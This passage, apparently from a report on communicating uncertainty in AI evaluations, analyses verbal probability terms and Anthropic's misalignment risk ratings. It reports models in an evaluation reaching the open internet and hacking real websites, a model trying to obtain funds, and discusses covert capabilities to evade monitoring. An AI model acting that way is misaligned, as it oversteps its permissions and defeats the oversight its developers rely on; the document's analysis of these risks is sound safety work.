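|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 0 to 8 points | 13% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
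| 0 to 15 points | 29% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 0 to 25 points | 52% | Roughly even chance | No term | About as likely as not |
| 0 to 30 points | 61% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |

A 29% chance that a model exceeds the threshold is slightly higher than the chance of tossing two heads in a row, though calling it "unlikely" sounds reassuring. A developer that released ten models with this rating would expect about three of them to exceed the threshold. "Unlikely" describes only the probability, so the report also has to explain how bad exceeding the threshold would be.

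All three scales are also coarse at the low end, where claims about catastrophes belong. The US scale stops at 1%. The IPCC's lowest term covers both a one in 150 chance and a one in a million chance, and the lowest British term covers those and one in 25 as well. None of the scales therefore offers a suitable definition for a developer that wants to describe a catastrophic risk as "very low". The developer could add terms that each cover a tenfold range, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100 and one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, but it would still have to explain how it could tell such small chances apart. Printing the number next to the word avoids most of these difficulties.

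### A separate scale for evidence

A confidence rating is a word such as "low" or "high" for the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but the guidance note gives no formula, and authors may assign different levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement.

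The evidence behind the invented 29% is limited. The developer has one set of 100 tasks, a test of ten wordings on an older model, and a range for the elicitation gap taken from other people's models and tasks. Agreement is low, because another expert could defend an upper limit of 8 or 25 points for the gap. The result therefore deserves low confidence. The developer could claim more confidence in the narrower judgement that its own methods would not produce a solve rate above 60%, because most of the evidence for that is measured.

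The IPCC's note reserves likelihood terms for findings held with high or very high confidence. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the developer from calling the result "unlikely". The developer would instead have to describe the evidence and agreement, rate its confidence as low and explain why. The IPCC has not always applied the rule strictly. Its 2019 report on the oceans gives "likely" ranges for sea-level rise with medium confidence.

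Under the US directive, an analyst may give both a likelihood and a confidence level but must not put them in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. If a report says "We have low confidence that the model is unlikely to exceed the threshold," one reader will think the model may well exceed it, and another will think the chance is small but the evidence is poor. "We have high confidence that an attack is possible" is just as bad, because a hasty reader may remember only "high" and "attack".

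For the invented evaluation, a statement that follows the directive could be: "A skilled attacker is unlikely (about 29%) to be able to get a solve rate above 60% from this model. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends on a range for the elicitation gap that we chose by judgement. With no gap the chance would be 4%, and with a gap of up to 30 points it would be 61%."

In June 2026, METR likewise gave its "likely unable" verdict on Claude Mythos 5 in one sentence and explained in the next what a more confident assessment would need. METR gave no number for "likely", so readers learned how to improve the evidence but not what probability METR assigned to being wrong.

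### From "very low" to "low"

For about a year, Anthropic has rated the risk that its models' own misaligned actions could lead to a catastrophe, though the definition of that risk has varied slightly between reports. The first rating was in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published as practice for later obligations.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's wording |
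|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing increased uncertainty, although its arguments still supported "very low". *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August edition, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from the cases it covers is "very low based on these claims", but that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low".

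Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the uncertainty to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes one in which models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An incident like this weakens any argument that "we would have seen it", even if the harm was small.

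Anthropic's case for its rating has eight main claims. It splits the risk into several kinds of misalignment, and treats the risk from each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Unlike pervasive misalignment, "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only under particular conditions. "Covert capabilities" are abilities to evade the checks Anthropic uses to monitor its models.

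| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment exists | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | "low" |
| 5 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" |
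| 6 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" |
| 7 | The list of ways things could go wrong | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | "low" |

Anthropic defines its kinds of misalignment with some care, but none of the definitions, which Mowshowitz goes through, gives a number for "unlikely", "somewhat likely" or "low". The misalignment section also has no heading for a scale of such words. The US, British and IPCC scales don't include "somewhat likely" or "somewhat unlikely", so a reader can't assume that Anthropic was using one of them.

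### Why undefined words cannot be multiplied

Anthropic's formula multiplies probabilities, so its conclusion depends on the probabilities readers assign to the words. Claims 3 and 6 together cover unknown pervasive misalignment. For simplicity, this example assumes that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless somebody stopped it. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 20%, the top of the US range, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as 50%. Another might take them as 0.1% and 70%.

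| Reader | Misalignment exists | Nobody stops it | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Relaxed | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% |

The two results differ by a factor of more than 300, though both readers accept both claims as worded. Few people would call a 10% chance of catastrophe "very low".

In a longer chain, every step can be likely while the whole chain is unlikely. Part of Claim 5 rests on four steps: a misaligned model would try more than once, many of its attempts would fall where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each step is "likely" in the US sense, given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is between 0.55⁴ and 0.80⁴, or 9% and 41%, which is "very unlikely" or "unlikely" on the same scale. For the whole chain to be "likely", the steps would have to average at least 86%, which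 is "very likely" under the directive. Anthropic may well believe that each step is that probable, but a reader can't tell from the word "likely".

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong result when claims can fail together. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. The table below uses invented numbers and again assumes that misalignment leads to catastrophe unless somebody stops it.

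| Invented example | Chance of this case | Pervasive misalignment exists | Anthropic stops the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strong covert capabilities | 80% | 1% | 90% |
| Strong covert capabilities | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | 2.8% | 74% |

Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 2.8% × 26%, or 0.7%. Working out each case separately and adding them gives 0.8 × 1% × 10% + 0.2 × 10% × 90%, or 1.9%. The first answer is too low because misalignment is most likely where the defences are weakest. In this example, Anthropic would stop the harm in only about a third of the cases with misalignment, not the 74% that the averages imply. Mowshowitz objects to Claim 6 on these grounds, arguing that if the misalignment is still unknown, Anthropic's checks have missed it, and it is hard to see why its defences would work.

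Words like "low" are even harder to define, because Anthropic applies them to expected harm, which combines probability with severity. A likelihood scale covers only probability, so a developer would need to name the harm and then give its chance, for example "a 1% chance per year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people".

Some conclusions follow even without numbers. A total cannot be smaller than its largest part, so if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the overall risk cannot be "very low". Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 therefore raises the overall rating to "low", regardless of any change in Anthropic's uncertainty.

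### Critics and defenders of the rating

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. In May, METR had similarly agreed with the February rating for automated research but found the evidence inadequate.

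METR's agreement is some reassurance, but less than it seems. If Anthropic means one in 1,000 by "low" and METR means one in 50, their estimates differ by a factor of 20 even though they use the same word. The members of Kent's board likewise agreed on wording but meant different odds.

Mowshowitz disputes several of the claims, including Claim 7. If a developer identifies and prepares for eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, its success with those eight is weak evidence about a ninth. Yet Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the overall rating and would have chosen "low" even after accepting every claim and lowering Claim 8 to "very low", because the whole argument might be mistaken.

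A developer can be right to raise its risk rating because it has become less certain, without confusing likelihood with strength of evidence. Suppose it thinks the yearly risk is 0.1% if its safety argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. When it is 99% sure the argument is sound, its overall estimate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. If an embarrassing incident lowers its confidence to 90%, the estimate rises to 0.59%. The risk the developer should act on has roughly quadrupled, even though nobody has found a new danger and the argument still supports 0.1%.

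A single cautious rating also suits the people who must decide how much security to pay for. A pair of ratings such as "very low risk, low confidence" leaves them to work out what the two mean together, and some will ignore the confidence rating. If weaker evidence must raise the risk rating, a developer also can't make its model look safer by testing it less.

But the single word doesn't show what the developer should do next. A developer that has found more danger needs stronger safeguards, while one that has become less sure of its evidence may need better tests. Anthropic stated its reason next to the rating, so a careful reader of the report can tell which case applies, but the Axios headline was that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising". The report would have been clearer if it had given the estimate that the argument supports, the chance that the argument is wrong, and the combined figure.

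### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A likelihood term would have helped even more with the same August report's claim about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research, where a doubling matters for one of Anthropic's thresholds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In public, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

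METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". With a central estimate so close to two, the chance that the true speed-up was above two can't have been far below one half. That chance is probably a "realistic possibility" in British terms and "unlikely" or a "roughly even chance" in American ones, whereas "not yet" suggests near certainty that the speed-up was below two.

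METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. "Plausible" is not on any of the three scales either. METR's assessment of October 2026 was more informative about the speed-up. Most of its team thought that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and METR added that 1.3 or three times would not have been surprising. It also attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, which it called a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Readers can dispute these numbers, and later evidence can support or undermine them.

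### Keeping score

A table of definitions makes the use of words consistent, but the judgements they express can still be inaccurate. An evaluator could use "unlikely" to mean 20–45% in every report and still be wrong if the events described that way happened 70% of the time. A set of judgements is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

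Evaluators can check how accurate their stated probabilities are if they record them before anyone knows the answers. The questions also need clear answers and a date by which somebody will look up the results. They can then calculate a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

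Suppose that the developer in the invented evaluation had recorded five judgements when it released its previous model:

| Judgement (invented) | Probability | Outcome | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security firm reports a real break-in that used the model within six months | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Somebody publishes a working jailbreak within a month | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| The next model scores above 40% on the same tasks | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
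| An outside tester finds a leaked answer that the developer missed | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| An outside team's score differs from the developer's by more than 10 points | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.24 |

The developer did barely better than somebody who answered 50% every time, and one confident mistake accounted for most of the error. Without the leaked answer, the average would have been 0.10. Five judgements are far too few to conclude much. Even with 20 judgements at 29%, a perfectly calibrated evaluator would expect about six of the events to happen, and anything from two to ten would be unsurprising.

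An evaluator can expect the best Brier score only by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe the chance is 29% and write 29%, their expected score is 0.29 × 0.71² + 0.71 × 0.29², or 0.21. Writing 5% to sound reassuring raises the expected score to 0.26, which is worse. Calibration alone is easier to fake, because an evaluator who gives every event the same average probability can be well calibrated without telling readers which events are more likely. The Brier score also improves when an evaluator gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

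Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated, and when they erred, they were mostly underconfident, giving probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified. So vague language can come from people who know more than they are willing to put in writing. AI evaluators may instead be overconfident, but nobody can tell without a comparable record of their judgements.

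Only some of the claims in an evaluation report could ever enter such a record.

| Claim | What would settle it | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| The next model will score above 60% on these tasks | The next test | Yes |
| Three experienced testers with a month and 200 million tokens per attempt could get above 60% | Hiring them | Yes, at a price |
| The developer's monitoring would catch a model that misused its internet access | Planted cases, or a later search of the records | Yes |
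| The model cannot carry out a given attack | One success would disprove it; no number of failures would prove it | Only with a deadline and agreed methods |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | A discovery would count against it; finding nothing would settle little | Hardly |
| The risk of catastrophe is "low" | Years without a catastrophe fit many different levels of risk | No |

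The claims that matter most are about low probabilities, which are hard to check against outcomes. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe were 2%, there would still be an 82% chance of ten years without one. A rating can also change the outcome it describes, because a developer that calls a risk "low" instead of "very low" may add the safeguards that prevent the harm. The Brier score also hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.98 and 0.998.

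Evaluators can, however, score the premises of an unscorable claim, such as the premise that the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If Anthropic had recorded in February a 95% chance that its filters covered all contractor chats, that judgement would now have a score of 0.90. The incident with 141,006 cases of open internet access would count in the same way against a confident claim about monitoring. A developer whose premises keep scoring badly has reason to distrust its conclusion, even if the conclusion is never tested.

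The 29% in the invented evaluation can't be scored because "a skilled attacker" could be almost anyone. To produce an estimate that could be scored, the developer would have to make a new one for a team of three testers with a month and a token limit, record it with a date before the work began, and publish the result whichever way it came out.

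## How readers understand these statements

The developer in the invented evaluation could write that a skilled attacker is "unlikely" to exceed the 60% threshold, that the chance of this is 29%, or both. Psychologists have measured how people interpret such statements, mostly in climate reports, intelligence assessments and official statistics.

### Words without numbers

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public read the likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2007 report, and his group later ran a similar test in 24 countries. In the later test, participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports, including one that said heat waves would "very likely" become more frequent, and estimated the probability the writers meant. The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but according to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, the vast majority took it to mean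 around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, reports that 10,000 people took part and that only 27% read the terms as the IPCC intended.

Readers tend to interpret extreme probability terms as closer to 50% than the writer intended. If a developer calls a 5% chance "very unlikely", readers may therefore think the chance is considerably higher.

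Readers' interpretations of milder terms are less predictable. In one of Budescu's studies, the average reading of "unlikely" was 44%. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), it was 29%, the same as the invented result. But individual answers had a standard deviation of about 21 points, so readers one standard deviation below and above the average would put the chance at 8% and 50%. The developer would get nearly the same range, 4% to 52%, by changing its estimate of the elicitation gap from zero to 25 points.

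Writers may not notice the problem, because each person's own use of a word can seem consistent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Wintle and colleagues cite studies in which people interpreted the same word differently depending on how severe the outcome was, so readers may interpret "unlikely" differently for a failed test than for a catastrophe.

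### Numbers beside the words

Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of giving readers the official meaning of a term. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, and showed them eight statements from US intelligence reports. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each statement was meant to convey.

The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges would share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

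| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

A page of definitions at the back of a 186-page risk report will probably help few readers. Fewer than half of the people given a link to definitions clicked it, and those who did clicked it for only two of the eight statements on average. In Budescu's international study, participants opened the table of definitions only one time in eight.

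The brackets made the task easier because participants could copy the numbers. Even so, about one in five best estimates fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. The benefit was smaller in Budescu's international study, where correct readings rose from 27% to 40%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's overlapping ranges may have confused people, since a reader might reasonably think "likely" stops where "very likely" begins. They also cite a study in which writing "0–33%" instead of "<33%" gave readings closer to the intended ones.

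The order of the verbal term and the number can also matter. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment with four versions of the same estimate: "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came first or stood alone, people tended to pick outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it, as though the word meant "never happens". When the number came first and the word followed in brackets, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. The developer should therefore write "a 29% chance (unlikely)" instead of "unlikely (29%)".

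In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales by setting each term's range to match what people already meant by it. Readers understood these scales better than the official climate and intelligence ones. However, much of the intelligence work used a small group of Canadian analysts, and the larger public sample in Wintle and colleagues' study agreed better with the US scale. A developer is unlikely to know its readers well enough to build a scale for them, and printing the number is easier.

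A printed range can also be narrower than the official one. In recommendations to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) proposed that authors could write "Likely (65%–75%)" where the data justified it, even if the standard range for "likely" were 60–85%. In the invented evaluation, the developer would leave out information it has if it printed the standard US range for "unlikely", 20–45%.

Analysts may at first resist using numbers to state likelihood. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added figures such as "1/10" to its words for likelihood. Barnes, who promoted the change, reported that staff worried the numbers would look like scientific measurements but grew used to them. The numbers also made people pay more attention to the judgements.

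### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can express the same probability and still suggest different actions. "There is a small chance that the model exceeds the threshold" makes readers think of how that might happen, while "The model is unlikely to exceed the threshold" makes them think of why it might not. Psychologists call this property directionality. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* describes most verbal probabilities as directing attention either to an event happening or to it not happening, whereas a number has no fixed direction.

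Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when its effectiveness was described as "some possibility" as when it was described as "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A writer's choice of words can therefore influence a decision without changing the stated probability.

This lets developers choose a convenient phrase. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" directs attention towards the danger, while Anthropic's "very unlikely" directs it away. In Wintle and colleagues' study, readings also varied more for negative terms than for positive ones, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

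Adding a number reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the developer still chooses which outcome to state. "A 29% chance of exceeding the threshold" and "a 71% chance of staying below it" are equivalent, but the second sounds better. A report could print both, or always give the probability of the dangerous outcome so that readers can compare models.

Stating a probability as a number may also make the uncertainty seem fixed. In three studies using indirect tests of association, *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* found that people linked verbal probabilities with uncertainty that can change and numerical ones with uncertainty that cannot. If that applies here, a reader may take the 29% as permanent, even though better scaffolds could raise it within months. Reports should therefore give the date of the estimate near the number.

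### Error bars

Even researchers often misread error bars. In 2005, Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a figure on a website until two averages with error bars were just significantly different. The 473 responses showed widespread mistakes, and many people did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals.

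It is hard to judge from error bars whether two scores differ significantly. Suppose two models took different cyber tests and scored 48% and 32%, each with a standard error of 5.7 points. The 16-point difference is just significant at the 5% level. Yet the 95% confidence intervals, 37% to 59% and 21% to 43%, overlap by about 6 points, while bars of one standard error leave a gap of nearly 5. A reader who expects significant results to have separate bars would therefore call the difference significant if the chart showed standard errors, but not if it showed confidence intervals. If both models had taken the same tasks, a paired comparison could change the result again, so it is safer to report the difference between the models with its own interval.

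In 2014, Hoekstra and colleagues gave 120 psychology researchers and 442 psychology students six false statements about a confidence interval. On average, both groups accepted more than three. One common mistake is to say that there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside the particular interval reported. For a safety report this is a fairly mild error, since a Bayesian calculation with little prior information often gives almost the same interval. A worse error would be to assume that the interval of 37% to 59% in the invented evaluation also accounts for grader error and the elicitation gap. A few words in the caption naming what the bar leaves out would prevent that.

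The kind of chart also affects how readers judge uncertainty. Correll and Gleicher found in 2014 that people reading bar charts with error bars tended to judge values inside the bar as more likely than values the same distance above its top. In a chart of dangerous abilities, this would make readers underestimate the chance that the true score is higher than the measured one. Their online participants' judgements matched the statistics more closely when they saw gradient plots, which fade as values become less likely, or violin plots, which get narrower. A developer can avoid the solid bar by showing the score as a dot with a labelled interval.

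### What uncertainty does to trust

A developer may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the result or the developer. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports four experiments on this question, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence warning that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

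The table gives the combined results of all four experiments. Each effect is the difference from readers who saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations.

| Effect on readers | Verbal caveat | Estimate with a range |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain they thought the number was | +0.88 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the number | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Trust in the source | −0.21 | −0.03 |

The vague sentence reduced trust far more than the range did, perhaps because it left people to imagine how wrong the number might be. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since some readers had never considered that it might be wrong. Printing a range barely reduced trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. A phrase like "low risk, but with substantial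 uncertainty", which Anthropic used in February 2026, resembles the vague sentence more than the range.

Wording can also be too gentle to convey uncertainty. Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not make people think a number was less certain. In a field test on the BBC News website with 1,531 responses, one version of an article gave an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers of that version noticed the uncertainty slightly more than readers of the plain figure, and trusted the number and the statisticians just as much.

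People noticed the range but paid little attention to its width. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers of the invented evaluation might therefore respond the same way to the misleading interval of 44% to 52% and the full one of 40% to 71%. The developer has to explain what the width means for the decision, for instance that the full interval includes the 60% threshold and the narrow one does not.

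Another worry is that opponents will use the uncertainty. A critic of the invented model could quote the 61% chance for the largest gap, and a supporter could quote the 4% for no gap. Van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment used migration figures because people disagree strongly about migration. Participants with negative views of migration trusted the figures less in every format, but stating the uncertainty did not affect them differently from anyone else. In other research, however, people interpreted ranges to suit their beliefs about climate change or gun laws. An experiment with a single short article also cannot show how an organised campaign would use a risk report.

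Printing a central estimate with the range makes it harder for a campaign to discredit the result by pointing to its uncertainty. In the third experiment, a range alone reduced trust in the number, but a range with a central estimate did not significantly reduce it. Leaving the uncertainty out is also risky, because an opponent who finds it later can accuse the developer of hiding it.

### Whether numbers look too solid

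Some intelligence officials make the opposite objection, that a number such as 29% looks more scientific than the judgement behind it. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) predicted that if numbers create this illusion of rigour, people who see them will be more willing to act and less interested in waiting for more information.

The experiment used invented decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Participants read intelligence with probabilities given either in words, such as "likely", or in numbers, such as "65 percent". They then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to learn more, on seven-point scales.

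The 1,458 online participants were less willing to act, by 0.45 points on average, when they were given numbers instead of words. Another group, of 199 military students and officials, saw one version of the hostage rescue. Their average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main sample of 208 officials, who saw all three decisions, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are good evidence that numbers do not make people reckless, but weaker evidence that they make officials more careful.

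Part of the effect may come from how Friedman and colleagues translated the words. They replaced "likely" with 65%, but Wintle and colleagues' participants took "likely" to mean 73% on average. If the officials read "likely" the same way, those who saw words supported the mission more because they thought it had a better chance than those who saw numbers did. That would still favor using numbers, because the words would have made the evidence look stronger than the analysts intended.

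Numbers had a clearer drawback when people had to produce them. In a second experiment, officials and online participants made 61,901 estimates about international affairs. Those who used percentages were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were poor at the task to begin with. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure starts from 100% and comes down only a little, whereas "very likely" covers chances as low as 80%. If staff surveys like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 replaced vague options with percentages, the answers would be clearer but perhaps more extreme.

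Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied the judgements of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Even so, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* warns that people can attach a number to a judgement that no calculation supports, and that such numbers are often overconfident. This is another reason to mark the figures in an uncertainty budget that rest on judgement.

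Decision-makers may also reduce several estimates to one. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the building at 60%, and other analysts said 40%. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and that in other accounts he treated it as a coin toss. An executive given 4%, 29% and 61% for the invented model might likewise settle on "about a third". But each figure depends on a different assumption about the elicitation gap, so the executive would do better to ask which assumption is right.

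### Anthropic's August rating in the press

None of these experiments used an AI evaluation. The benefit of printing numbers beside words probably applies to AI evaluations too, since it appeared in many countries and with both climate and intelligence reports. The results on trust are less certain to apply, because they mostly concern official statistics, while an AI developer has a financial stake in its evaluation results. Most of the terms tested stood for chances between about 5% and 95%. How people read "very low" for a catastrophe with a chance well below 1% is a separate question, and the coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates some of the difficulties.

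After cybersecurity incidents made Anthropic less certain, it raised its misalignment rating to "low" but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted by The Next Web. Axios reported the change and the incidents but not that statement, so its readers could easily conclude that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous. Axios did quote Anthropic saying it was "less confident" in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier ones.

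SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) changed the wording more. It described the rating as the "chance" that models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, and placed this among "smaller hazards" than catastrophes. But according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), which quotes the report's definitions, Anthropic was rating the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that remained after safeguards. This rating could be "low" even if minor tampering were common, as long as the tampering hardly ever led to disaster. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the phrase "smaller hazards", crediting SiliconANGLE.

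Another mistake was about why Anthropic kept Model 2 private. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident monitor, instead gave concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason. Safety may have been one reason, and Mowshowitz lists it among several plausible ones, but Anthropic had not said so. The monitor carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view.

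The Next Web came closest to the report's reasoning, and it also described a second rating that had moved from "very low" to "low". This rating covered the risk Anthropic's models had posed in February, and Anthropic revised it after discovering a specific gap in its safeguards, where biological filters had been off for contractors. The same pair of words therefore referred to two different kinds of news in one document. The Next Web also wrote that Anthropic had "raised the number" for misalignment, though the rating contained no number.

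These few articles are not a systematic sample, and journalists will always shorten a 186-page document. But Anthropic could have made some of the mistakes less likely by giving the harm, its estimated probability and the reason for the change in one summary sentence. Reporters tend to copy such sentences, as SC Media copied SiliconANGLE's.

### What officials and companies do with the findings

Some official readers want details that a rating cannot give. After Anthropic disclosed its security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it had come to succeeding. The office also asked about the rules for reporting incidents to Anthropic's leaders and the government, and about what Anthropic still did not know. A list of open questions, with a date for answering each, would help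 such readers more than the phrase "substantial uncertainty".

Expert reviewers can check the case for a rating. METR, for instance, did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported its "very low" rating for automated research (METR, 2026). But METR had unpublished material and could focus on one section, and few officials or executives will have that access or time.

Developers sometimes act on uncertain results. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI was responding to its own tests, and outside evaluators seem to have less influence.

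*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and other outside bodies. Casper, Singh and colleagues identified 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding.

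The true share without any response is probably lower than 86%, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The study also looked only at companies' public actions and did not measure whether they understood the findings, so it cannot show how often unclear statements of uncertainty caused a company not to respond. Some companies may have understood the findings and decided to do nothing.

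The study found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but governments took binding action in only one case. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix could make companies' responses more consistent. Under such procedures, a company would at least have to respond when an evaluator writes "we cannot rule this out."

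## Stating the result against a threshold

In the invented evaluation, the developer's best estimate of a skilled attacker's solve rate is 55.5%, with a standard uncertainty of 8.0 points and a 29% chance that the true rate is above the 60% threshold. The developer still has to decide how to treat the model, and further calculations on the uncertainty budget won't settle that.

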